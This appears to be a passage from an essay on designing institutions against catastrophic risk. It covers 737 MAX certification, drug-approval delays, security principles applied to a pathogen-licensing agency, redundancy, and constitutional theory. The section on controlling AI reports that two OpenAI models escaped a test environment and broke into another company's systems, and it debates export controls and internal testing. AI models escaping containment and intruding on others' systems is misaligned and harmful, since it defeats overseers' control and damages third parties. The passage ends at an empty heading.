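Judging each danger separately can also mislead. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, showed that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily prevent them all, even if each precaution would be worth its cost on its own. If each precaution costs a tenth of whatever income is left, ten of them would take about 65% of the original income.

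### The Boeing 737 MAX

Prior permission works only if the authority understands what it is permitting. On 8 March 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, approved the first Boeing 737 MAX as a new version of a model from 1967. Its flight control software had a new feature, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

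*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An earlier audit by the same office had found that Boeing made MCAS more powerful during flight testing and that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change.

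Part of the problem was that Boeing helped to certify its own aircraft. Under a programme mandated by Congress, the FAA delegates some certification work to manufacturers' employees. This is practical, since the FAA could hardly hire enough engineers who know each aircraft as well as its makers do. But the employees are paid by the company that wants the approval, and the auditors found that the arrangement did not make them independent enough.

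The rules also gave Boeing a reason to make new features look old, because changing an approved model is usually quicker than certifying a new one. Boeing was hurrying to compete with Airbus's A320neo, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Good Morning America reported a preliminary finding by House investigators that Boeing had played down the idea that MCAS was a "new system" to avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training. Using the quicker route for a heavily changed aircraft looks like a hack, but deceiving the regulator breaks the rules. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

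In the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, the committee's Democratic staff blamed "regulatory capture". The evidence only partly meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Boeing influenced its regulator, but Congress had ordered the delegation, and a loyal official with the same incomplete information might also have approved the aircraft. Making officials more honest would not have been enough. A permission regime still needs honest officials, because those who can refuse permission could take bribes to grant it.

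The aviation industry could learn from the MAX crashes because the harm, though terrible, was limited. American regulators grounded the plane for 20 months while Boeing repaired it. Repairing the permission system has taken longer. Of the 14 recommendations the inspector general made in 2021, two were still open in June 2026, one of them to update the rule on changes to existing models.

### What delay costs

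American drug law shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of requiring prior permission. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) intervened. Starting in 1960, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly delayed the sedative thalidomide by asking for more evidence. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, nearly all of them outside the United States. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that their drugs work and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling them.

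The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from about forty a year before the 1962 drug law to sixteen a year after it. He concluded that patients had lost more from missing good drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962.

Later evidence is more useful because it separates speed from strictness. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data.

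The right amount of caution also depends on what patients have to lose. Drug regulators usually accept a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated in 2019 that the best figure for advanced pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly all patients within five years, would be about 28%. Regulators have little incentive to accept that much risk, because a harmful drug has visible victims, while people who die waiting for a good one rarely know it could have saved them.

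This is a strong argument against demanding near-certainty about every new technology. It is weaker where the harm could be global, as in an epidemic, because regulators could not stop the harm by withdrawing a product, as the FDA can with a bad drug.

### Whether controlling AI is futile

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another AI company's systems. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, published in *Foreign Policy* and then posted on his blog on 3 August, Schneier called all attempts at control "futile", including restricting models to selected users, export controls, blocked queries, mandatory kill switches and pauses in research. This conclusion is in tension with his 2023 call for precautions.

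He argued that most controls are only national and do not reach models that people run on their own computers. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, a free model that he considered a rival to the American ones. A Czech company, Aisle, had reproduced the results of Anthropic's Mythos model in finding software vulnerabilities, using a smaller model and a better "harness", the software that controls what a model sees and does.

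Schneier also thinks controls hurt defenders. The company that OpenAI's models attacked could not use the leading American models to analyse the break-in, because their makers had restricted help with cybersecurity. It used a Chinese model instead. He wants the US government to make clear that it will not ban models with advanced hacking abilities, since defenders need them too.

Schneier's two positions are compatible up to a point. In 2023 he was imagining new institutions, some of them on a planetary scale, while in 2026 he was judging what existing ones could do "in the absence of any international consensus". Someone can want a worldwide permission regime and still think that a national one would achieve little. But his evidence supports "no longer sufficient" better than the much stronger "futile". Most of that evidence concerns software, where the skill used to find a vulnerability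 also helps to fix it, whereas knowing how to make a pathogen doesn't provide a vaccine.

A delay can be worthwhile if defenders use the time. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that downloadable models trailed the best closed ones in hacking ability by about half a year. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, it gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software, and Mozilla's 271 repairs to Firefox show what such a head start can achieve. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

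Restricted release is a private form of prior permission. The company decides who counts as a defender, and an organisation left off the list has no public standard to cite and no right of appeal. Schneier's complaint is strongest here, because a head start doesn't help the organisations that are excluded. A longer list would help more defenders but would also make a leak more likely.

Control can also begin before a model's release. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that tests tied to release dates miss what companies do with their newest models internally. She proposed testing the best internal models regularly, perhaps every quarter, and eventually placing resident examiners inside AI companies, like those in large banks. Her proposal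 avoids part of Schneier's objection, since the July attack came from inside a company that a government could inspect. It would still miss developers in countries that refuse inspections.

Toner also reported that the White House had begun to require safety tests of the most advanced models before release, in practice, though not formally. The states have mostly chosen to require disclosure. According to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects from deepfakes to rogue AI systems. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar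 on Frontier AI*, 2026). None of the three states requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model.

Even these laws are not secure. *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (The Progressive, 2026) reported that the Trump administration's policy framework of March 2026 called for overriding state AI laws, though New York was still registering developers in November. The laws also have gaps. Toner says no policy in force would have required anyone to report the July break-in. California requires developers to report losing control of a model only if someone dies or is injured as a result.

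## Principles of secure design applied to institutions

An agency that grants permissions is a target, because people who cannot meet its rules may try to deceive, bribe, infiltrate or overrule it. Computer scientists met a similar problem in the 1960s, when many people began sharing one computer, which had to let each of them do some things and not others. A decade later, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote down what the field had learned.

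Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called security a negative requirement: designers must show that nobody can misuse a system, which requires anticipating every possible threat. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight principles that make flaws fewer and less serious.

They also described a dispute that bears on Schneier's call to build security in. Some computer systems had started without protection and gained it later, but sceptics doubted that anyone could really change such basic design decisions afterwards.

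### The eight principles

| Principle | Definition | Institutional counterpart | Where the analogy fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the design small and simple | A short law with few exceptions | Exceptions often protect people whom a simple rule would treat unfairly |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule grants it | Prior permission | Refusal can cost lives too, as when it delays a vaccine |
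| Complete mediation | Check every access, every time | A check on each use of a power, not just on appointment | Officials can check only a sample |
| Open design | Do not depend on keeping the design secret | Published rules and procedures | Legislatures may take years to close a published loophole |
| Separation of privilege | Require two keys held by different parties | A bill needs the consent of two chambers | The key holders can share a party, a boss or a fear |
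| Least privilege | Give each user only the powers the task needs | A constitution that lists the government's powers | Courts and officials can stretch the list |
| Least common mechanism | Minimise what all users share and depend on | Several regulators instead of one ministry | Equal treatment requires some shared rules |
| Psychological acceptability | Make protection easy to use correctly | Procedures that people understand | Citizens must also accept the rules as legitimate |

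Some of these counterparts come from *Zero Trust State*, an essay that treats the United States Constitution as a security design. The essay compares the separation of powers to least common mechanism, but least privilege and separation of privilege seem closer. Giving lawmaking to Congress and trials to the courts applies least privilege, since each body gets only the powers it needs for its own job. Requiring both the president and two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty applies separation of privilege.

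Saltzer and Schroeder said the principles "serve best as warnings", not as absolute rules. A design that violates one may still be sound, but its designers should find out why the violation does no harm.

Smith (2012) reviewed how the eight principles had fared in industry and found that five were thriving, while practitioners had largely given up on simplicity, complete mediation and psychological acceptability. Software companies sell new versions by adding features, and every feature makes the system more complicated. Legislators have a similar incentive to add provisions, because they can take credit for a new one more easily than for deleting an old one.

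### A licensing agency for dangerous pathogens

Suppose a country sets up an agency to license laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. The agency oversees 200 laboratories, none of which may keep, modify or transfer a listed pathogen without its consent. Its main task is to protect the public from a release. It must also protect its records of which laboratories hold which pathogens, and it must protect useful research, because a total ban would be easy to administer but would leave the country without vaccines.

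| Adversary | Abilities | Likely aim | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Can apply under false pretences | A licence or a delivery | Refusal by default, checks of identity and need |
| Insider at the agency or a laboratory | Has legitimate access and knows the checks | To approve, overlook or take something | Two reviewers, inspectors who rotate, limited access to files |
| Captured leadership | Appoints staff, sets priorities, grants waivers | Easy approval for favoured laboratories | No waivers by one person, published reasons, an outside auditor |
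| Hostile state | Has money, patience and trained agents, and can threaten families | The agency's records, or a recruit inside it | Vetting, divided records, reviewers chosen at random |

Under a fail-safe default, an application that nobody answers is refused. American drug law had the opposite default until 1962. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred refusal partly because wrongful refusals are easier to notice than wrongful approvals. A wrongly refused applicant will complain to the agency, but a wrongly approved one will keep quiet.

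Complete mediation is harder to achieve. A licence records the result of a past check, and Saltzer and Schroeder warned designers to be sceptical of relying on remembered results. A laboratory licensed in January may have a new director and an unhappy technician by June. The agency can't watch every freezer, but it can check again whenever a pathogen is transferred or a laboratory changes its senior staff.

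Under the principle of open design, the agency can publish its criteria and inspection procedures so that outsiders can look for gaps. It can still keep inspection dates and the locations of stocks secret, just as a system can keep passwords secret without hiding how it works. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that some people with a military background would keep the design secret too, since attackers who don't know it run a greater risk of detection.

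Separation of privilege should apply more strictly to some decisions than to others. Smith illustrates fail-safe defaults with the back door of a shop, which stays locked to people outside but opens for anyone inside in an emergency. Similarly, the agency could require two officers to grant a licence but let one officer suspend it for a week. A longer suspension would need a second officer, so that one malicious or overcautious person could not keep a laboratory closed.

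A two-person rule gives little protection against someone who can coerce both people. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes a 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. The vault opened only if two managers worked together, so the thieves took both managers' families hostage and left with £26 million. The agency could make such coercion harder by choosing the second reviewer at random on the day of the decision. A hostile state would then have to threaten many officers instead of two.

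### What the safeguards cost

These invented but plausible figures assume 400 applications a year, five working days to review each one, and 200 working days per employee.

| Safeguard | Cost in time | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| One officer reviews each application | A week per application | 10 |
| A second officer reviews it independently | None if both work at once, about a week if they disagree | 10 |
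| Two inspectors visit each laboratory every year | Most of a week of the laboratory's time | 12 |
| Written reasons and an outside auditor | A day per decision | 6 |
| A duty officer can suspend a licence at any hour | Up to a week of lost work per suspension | 6 |
| Staff vetting and secure records | Several months before a recruit can start | 4 |

The minimal version of the agency needs 10 people and the full version needs 48. Keeping one duty officer on shift at all times takes six employees, because a year has 8,760 hours and each employee works about 1,600 of them. If the legislature requires all the safeguards but funds only ten people, the staff will probably carry them out only as a formality. The second reviewer, for example, will start to sign whatever the first has signed.

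Adding a second reviewer also means that the agency approves fewer dangerous applications but refuses more sound ones. Suppose each officer misses 10% of dangerous applications and wrongly refuses 5% of sound ones. If both must approve and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of dangerous applications get through, but the agency refuses almost 10% of sound ones. With 390 sound applications a year, that means 38 wrongful refusals instead of about 20. An appeals panel could correct many of these refusals, but it would also give dishonest applicants another chance.

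### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means using several layers of protection, so that no single failure is enough to cause the harm. For the agency, the layers might be the licence review, the inspections, and a separate check by whoever supplies the pathogen. If each layer fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand.

Layers of protection often fail for the same reason. Engineers call the share of a component's failures that have a common cause the beta factor. Suppose three layers each fail 10% of the time, and a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables all three. That cause alone makes all three fail 1% of the time. The remaining failures add less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the layers fail together about one time in a hundred, ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

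| Design | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers, each failing 10% of the time | 0.10% |
| The same, but 10% of failures share a cause | 1.07% |
| A fourth layer of the same kind | 1.01% |
| Three layers, each failing half as often | 0.51% |
| Three original layers, but only 1% of failures share a cause | 0.20% |

A fourth layer barely helps. Making the layers less alike helps much more, even if none of them becomes more reliable.

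A shared cause can make a system and its backups fail together. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes how a British Airways Boeing 747 lost power in all four engines in 1982 after flying through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean. The industry had considered such a failure so unlikely that it trained pilots to treat a warning of it as an instrument fault. In 1996, the guidance computer of the first Ariane 5 rocket shut down when its software produced a number too large to handle. It passed control to an identical backup, which had already failed in the same way, and the rocket broke up.

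The agency's three layers might rely on the same identity database, the same training course or the same minister. Using different databases and methods would reduce the overlap, but it would cost more and produce more disagreements. The security expert Dan Geer describes this trade-off for computers in *Cybersecurity and National Policy* (2010). He warns that where millions of machines are alike, an attacker needs only one piece of malicious software to attack them all, but he sympathises with managers who keep them alike because they have no other way to run so many consistently.

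Beta factors are based on accidents, but an attacker who learns that all three layers rely on one database will attack it every time. The agency should therefore treat one in a hundred as an estimate for accidents and ask separately which single person, record or office could defeat every layer.

Layers can also fail without anyone noticing. Downer describes a backup part in the Boeing 737's rudder control that the aircraft rarely used. In 1995, American regulators worried that it could break undetected, leaving the plane one failure from disaster. A second reviewer who has refused nothing for five years may likewise have stopped working as a safeguard. Geer suggests a rule that no system may fail silently, and the agency could follow it by occasionally submitting false applications that a careful reviewer should reject.

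### When more guards reduce security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could increase the danger. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes at length the three mechanisms he thought could cause this.

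One mechanism is the common-mode error, where an added component disables all the others. Sagan used the example of aircraft engines and assumed that 40% of engine failures, such as fires, destroy the other engines too. If each engine fails on one flight in ten, an unrealistically high rate that keeps the arithmetic simple, a plane with one engine is lost on 10% of flights. A second engine lowers this to 8.2%, but a third raises it to 11.5% because the added risk of a destructive failure outweighs the benefit of another spare. Guards pose the same problem because any of them may be disloyal. If each guard has a one in a thousand chance of being disloyal, a force of 50 has about a 5% chance of including at least one traitor.

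Another mechanism is social shirking. Unlike spare engines, people who serve as backups are aware of each other, and they may relax because they expect someone else to act. Bunn and Sagan describe a case from before the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, a US Army base in Texas. Two offices of a counterterrorism task force knew that the future gunman, Major Nidal Hasan, was writing to a suspected terrorist. Neither office was monitoring the messages, and each thought the other was.

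The last mechanism is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. Sagan applied it to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket. Managers at the company that made the booster first wanted to delay the launch, but they changed their minds when an official reminded them that a second seal backed up the first, although the cold weakened both. Other accounts emphasize pressure to launch or a gradual habit of accepting small faults, and all three explanations could be partly true.

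Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had shown that more guards could reduce security, but not that they do. The result depends on numbers nobody has measured. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard stops an attack 75% of the time, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn tried assuming instead that each extra guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15%, or 5%, of its current level. The chance that at least one guard stops the attack is then:

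| Guards | Minus 15 points each | Minus 15% each | Minus 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn found the first assumption the least plausible, since many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't see them fail once they reach six guards. He added that guards in a larger force may be more willing to fight, since some at American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from a serious attack because they were so outnumbered. A larger force can also have two people present at every critical task, as nuclear weapons handlers do, and one traitor among twenty matters less than one among five. But Bunn agreed that hurried expansion is dangerous, because managers do less thorough background checks and tire out the guards they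 have.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three mechanisms in *How a System Backfires*. Common-mode errors made extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made matters worse. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself, but it left the system more exposed to the other errors. These results illustrate Sagan's logic more than they test it. They depend heavily on the model's assumption that the number of guards grew while the capacity to supervise them stayed fixed.

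For the licensing agency, this is a reason to expand supervision as it adds staff and to give people different tasks. Two reviewers who each know that the other will read the file may both skim it. If one must look for reasons to refuse, and each must record a decision before seeing the other's, neither can leave the work to a colleague.

### Secure, distributed and scalable

Even with all these safeguards, the country has a single agency that a hostile state or a corrupt government could take over. Spreading the power among many bodies would reduce that danger, but the designers then face the trilemma Schneier mentioned between security, distribution and scale.

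The idea comes from blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep together. A blockchain is distributed if it does not depend on a few large operators. It is scalable if it can process more transactions than one ordinary computer could check, and secure if it withstands an attacker who controls a large share of the computers. If every computer checks every transaction, the ledger is secure and distributed but slow. A few powerful computers could check everything quickly, but users would depend on the owners of those computers. Splitting the ledger into a hundred separate ones makes it fast and distributed, but an attacker can take over one of them with about a hundredth of the resources needed to take over a single shared ledger.

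International pathogen licensing involves much the same choice. If every country had to approve every licence, no single captured government could let a dangerous laboratory through, but the system would grant hardly any licences. One world agency could decide quickly but would be a single point of failure. If each country licensed its own laboratories and all the others accepted its licences, the system would be quick and distributed but no more secure than its most careless member. Smith lists this last danger among his own principles as transitive trust, meaning that if A trusts B and B trusts C, A ends up trusting C.

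Schneier stated the trilemma more strongly than Vitalik Buterin, its author, does. Buterin presents it as a limit on simple designs and thinks engineers can avoid it by assigning small random groups of computers to check each part of the ledger. If an attacker controls 30% of all the computers, they have only about a one in 100,000 chance of controlling a majority in a random group of 100.

Random selection is less effective when the checkers are people, because institutions can't afford such large groups. If 30% of inspectors are corrupt, a random panel of three has a corrupt majority about 22% of the time, and a panel of nine about 10% of the time. Random selection would still be better than letting the laboratory choose its inspector. Governments can also compromise, for example by sharing standards and a register while individual countries carry out the inspections.

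### A decentralised alternative

In *Gaming the Future*, Allison Duettmann (2024) argues for going much further towards decentralisation. The text updates a book Duettmann wrote with the computer scientist Mark S. Miller and with Christine Peterson, a co-founder of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes advanced technologies. They agree with Schneier that the spread of technology threatens civilisation. But they also fear authoritarian attempts to control it, and want better tools for voluntary cooperation instead of a stronger central authority.

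Foresight Institute's *What to Expect From This Game* starts from the premise that people and organisations plan mostly without knowing each other's plans, and that institutions help by signalling what would be useful to do, as prices do. The hopes it sets out rest largely on "cryptocommerce", in which cryptography lets strangers, including AI systems, make and enforce agreements without a trusted middleman.

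Miller has spent much of his career on a form of computer security that suits this vision. Saltzer and Schroeder called its basic element a capability, an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. A program receives only the tickets it needs, so least privilege does not depend on an administrator who can open everything. Similarly, a laboratory could hold a digital ticket for one pathogen. Any supplier could verify the ticket without consulting a central register, so there would be no complete list for a spy to steal. However, cancelling a ticket already in circulation is harder than crossing a name off a list.

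This approach works best when the people at risk are parties to the agreement and can refuse it. But a laboratory and its supplier may both be content with a deal that creates a pandemic risk for people who had no say in it. Some authority therefore has to decide who may hold a dangerous pathogen. Decentralised methods can still improve enforcement, for instance by having several suppliers screen orders independently or having countries inspect each other.

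### Where institutions differ from computers

Unlike a processor, which only executes rules, an official interprets them. This can be an advantage, because an official can ask why an application that meets every criterion still looks wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that people must follow before they get access, which gives someone a chance to judge whether the access is needed. A requirement to explain to a colleague why a laboratory wants a particular strain would be a prescript. Nobody at Beanstalk had a similar chance to question the vote that emptied its accounts.

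Interpretation can also loosen a rule that nobody has amended, so a constitution's list of powers can expand in a way that a computer's list of permissions cannot. The US Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. In 1942 the Supreme Court held that this power allowed Congress to limit how much wheat an Ohio farmer, Roscoe Filburn, grew largely for use on his own farm. The Court reasoned that many such farmers together would affect the national market.

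Institutions are also hard to suspend while they are being fixed. Programmers can test a change on a copy of their software and restore the old version if it fails, but a country has no copy to test on. If the agency's legal authority lapsed, as that of the American chemical security programme did in 2023, a strict default of "no licence, no access" would make all 200 laboratories illegal overnight, although the materials in their freezers would still need guarding. A safer default would stop new work and transfers but require laboratories to keep guarding what they have. Geer argues more generally that defenders should expect break-ins and be able to operate in a degraded state.

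Trials and exercises can partly replace the test copy. The agency could start with ten laboratories, or hire people to try to deceive it. Bunn recommends learning from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites stage, but notes that these are less realistic because the guards know when a test is happening.

The most serious difference is that an attacker may gain the power to rewrite the design. Saltzer and Schroeder show how this can happen even inside a computer. To answer their question, "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?", someone must check not only whether O'Hara is on the list of people who may open the file, but also whether O'Hara can change the list, or change who may change it, and so on.

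In a computer, the chain of people who can override a safeguard usually ends with the machine's owner. In a state, it runs from the agency's director to the minister, the legislature and the constitution, and ends with people who could decide to ignore the constitution. The agency's founders can at least make the chain longer by putting a rule that requires two reviewers in a statute, where the director cannot waive it, and by requiring a year's delay before any repeal takes effect. The delay would give opponents of a repeal time to organise, but it would also slow well-intentioned corrections.

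Separate keys also lose much of their value when one group holds them all. *Zero Trust State* argues that political parties have had this effect in the United States. The Constitution does not mention parties, but the Senate's rules now give the majority party a majority on its committees. When the same party controls both chambers and the presidency, party discipline can cause checks that look independent on paper to fail together. A governing party that wanted to weaken the pathogen agency could repeal the two-reviewer rule, wait out the year, and appoint a new auditor in the meantime.

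## Designing for the worst official

A governing party that wants to cripple a safety agency can usually do so eventually, whatever the statute says. The agency's designers have to decide how badly they expect future officials to behave. The best-known answer comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, whose 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament* endorsed the maxim that designers of a constitution should assume that every man is "a knave" who acts only from private interest.

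Hume argued that political institutions should be designed as if every man were a knave. He admitted it was strange for this maxim to be "true in politics" but "false in fact", and explained it partly by the effect of parties. Honour restrains people in private life, but a politician who does something shameful for a party can count on its approval and soon stops caring what opponents think. Assemblies also decide by majority, so if private interest sways 51 members out of 100, the assembly acts as if none of them cared about the public.

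Hume's remedy was to divide power so that each part of government, in pursuing its own interest, also served the public. In Britain, the House of Commons controlled the money and could have taken the Crown's powers one by one. Hume thought it held back because the Crown had so many offices to give away that most members stood to lose by weakening it. The opposition called this corruption. Hume replied that some of it was necessary, and that the opposition should have asked how much was dangerous.

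### Safeguards that need rivals

James Madison used a similar idea to defend the proposed US Constitution. In *Federalist* 51 (1788), he wrote that ambition "must be made to counteract ambition", by which he meant tying each official's personal interest to the powers of the office. A vain senator who cares nothing for liberty will still resist a president who ignores the Senate, because a weaker Senate makes its members less important. Madison regarded elections as the main control on government and these rivalries as "auxiliary precautions". He had little faith in written limits alone, which he called "parchment barriers".

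Madison's safeguards depend on rivals who gain from catching each other, as when an opposition party searches for abuses. This is in tension with Schneier's hope for institutions with less conflict, because a reform that aligned everyone's interests might also remove their motive to check each other.

Designers can reduce conflict and still have officials check one another if they are careful about where they reduce it. Parties could spend less on campaigns, and laboratories could share their research, while the laboratories' inspectors still answered to a different minister and earned promotion by finding faults. But rivalry between offices also has drawbacks. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that American intelligence agencies had failed to pool what they knew. Hume's remarks on party loyalty help explain why these checks can fail together when one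 party fills all the offices.

### The case for assuming the worst

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan defended Hume's maxim in *The Reason of Rules* (1985; Econlib hosts chapter 4, *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*). Like Hume, they did not claim that everyone is selfish. They compared a constitution to a building contract. A homeowner chooses a builder with a good reputation but still has a lawyer draft the contract as if the builder were a crook, because the contract is there to protect against crooks.

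They also argued that worse-than-average people do more harm than better-than-average people do good. Suppose harm equals the square of how much an official abuses power, and half of all officials abuse none while half abuse 10 units. The average official abuses 5 units, which would cause 25 units of harm, but the average harm is 50 because half the officials cause 100 each. Designers who plan for the average official will make safeguards too weak.

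By the same arithmetic, an official who abuses about 7 units would cause the average amount of harm, so designers should plan for someone worse than average but not for a complete knave. Brennan and Buchanan say only that the right model is somewhat closer to the worst case. A later paper, *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Choice*, argues that all the existing defences of modelling officials as selfish fail, including the one based on increasing harm.

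A good official can also prevent enormous harm. In September 1983 a Soviet computer system warned of incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and reported it as a false alarm. Rules designed for the worst official would probably not have left him that discretion. The argument from disproportionate harm is therefore weaker for catastrophic risks than it first appears, because one official's good judgement may prevent as much harm as another's malice could cause.

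Brennan and Buchanan's remaining arguments are about how selfishness spreads. In one of their examples, a player gains only $1 by cheating someone who plays fair, but loses $20 by playing fair with a cheat. Someone who cares a little about the other player would give up the extra dollar, but only if they expected about 90% of other players to do the same. A small minority of cheats can therefore make almost everyone cheat in self-defence. High office also tends to attract the people who most want power over others, much as a monopoly licence goes to the bidder who plans to exploit it most.

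Strict rules block good actions as well as bad ones. A constitutional ban on budget deficits, for instance, would restrain reckless politicians but might also stop sensible ones from stabilising the economy.

### Vermeule's objection

In *The Constitution of Risk* (2013), the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule treats constitutions as devices for managing risk. He distinguishes first-order risks, which come from technology, nature or the market, from second-order risks, which come from how a society designs its institutions, divides power among them and selects officials. The escape of a pathogen is a first-order risk, while the second-order risks include the chance that a minister will use the pathogen agency to punish a political opponent's laboratory.

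Vermeule distinguishes two ways to manage second-order risks. Precautionary constitutionalism, which he attributes to Hume, puts safeguards against the worst abuses of power above everything else. Optimizing constitutionalism, which he prefers, weighs the danger of abuse against the dangers of a government too weak to act, and accepts some abuse so that officials can do useful work. On this view, if a second team of inspectors would cost $5 million a year and prevent $1 million of corruption, a society should put up with the corruption.

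Hume is an odd opponent for him, because in the same essay Hume asked how much royal influence over Parliament was safe, as an optimizer would.

The book's second chapter, *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, raises four objections to constitutional precautions, the first being that they can be futile. Opponents of the US Constitution wanted to ban standing armies in peacetime. Alexander Hamilton replied that Pennsylvania and Massachusetts had already had to raise troops against internal revolts, and that a government facing a real threat would reinterpret or ignore such a ban. Vermeule thinks judges behave similarly in a crisis, when they tend to find that some old statute authorises whatever the president has done.

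Precautions can also endanger other things people value. Requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt for a conviction protects innocent defendants, but it also frees some guilty people, who may hurt others. The rule may still be right, but judging whether it is requires weighing those harms as well as wrongful convictions.

The most damaging charge against precautions is that they can cause the harm they were meant to prevent. Vermeule argues that Ackerman's plan to require ever-larger majorities for renewing emergency powers may make legislators more willing to grant them in the first place, because they know the powers will be hard to renew. He also suggests that checks and balances could lead to dictatorship if they block reform for so long that the public welcomes someone who removes them. Some political scientists see this pattern in Latin America, but José Antonio Cheibub has argued that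 countries with presidential systems were less stable to begin with. Vermeule acknowledges that the evidence is uncertain.

Finally, precautions may be unnecessary where a remedy is available later. In 1819 the Supreme Court barred states from taxing a federal bank because "the power to tax involves the power to destroy". When the Court used the same reasoning in 1928 to strike down a state tax on oil sold to the Coast Guard, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, writing that the power to tax is not the power to destroy "while this Court sits". Judges could strike down a destructive tax when one appeared and let ordinary taxes stand.

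### Appointments while the Senate is away

Vermeule's main worked example is a dispute about vacant offices. An American president needs the Senate's consent to fill senior posts, but the Constitution lets the president fill vacancies temporarily during "the Recess of the Senate". In January 2012 President Obama used this power during a break within the Senate's session, rather than between sessions, to put three members on the National Labor Relations Board. The board rules on disputes between employers and unions, and without the three it would have had too few members to decide cases. Noel Canning, a bottling company that lost a case before the board, challenged the appointments.

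A federal appeals court ruled for the company in 2013. It held that "the Recess" covers only the break between sessions. The judges feared that a looser reading would eventually let presidents appoint whomever they liked over a weekend or a lunch break.

Vermeule thought the court had considered only one danger. Its rule protected the Senate's check on the president, but it would also leave offices empty. At the time, 41 of the 100 senators could block a nominee by filibuster, so the ruling gave more power to an obstructive minority. Vermeule told Harvard Law School that "pent-up frustration" might lead a president to reinterpret the Constitution so radically that the Senate's check vanished.

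He proposed two milder rules. One would follow past practice and allow appointments during breaks of roughly ten days or more. The other would allow them during any break of more than three days, since the Constitution forbids either chamber to adjourn for longer than that without the other's consent. Both rules would prohibit appointments during lunch breaks but still allow them during longer breaks within a session.

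Later events partly support Vermeule. In June 2014 the Supreme Court unanimously found Obama's appointments invalid because it counted the break as only three days. But a five-justice majority accepted appointments during longer breaks within a session and said that anything under ten days would normally be too short, which is close to Vermeule's first rule. A mild backlash had already occurred in November 2013, when the Senate's majority abolished the filibuster for most appointments after a long fight over blocked nominees. Presidents gained power over appointments because the Senate changed its own rules, not because they defied the Constitution.

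### Turley's critique

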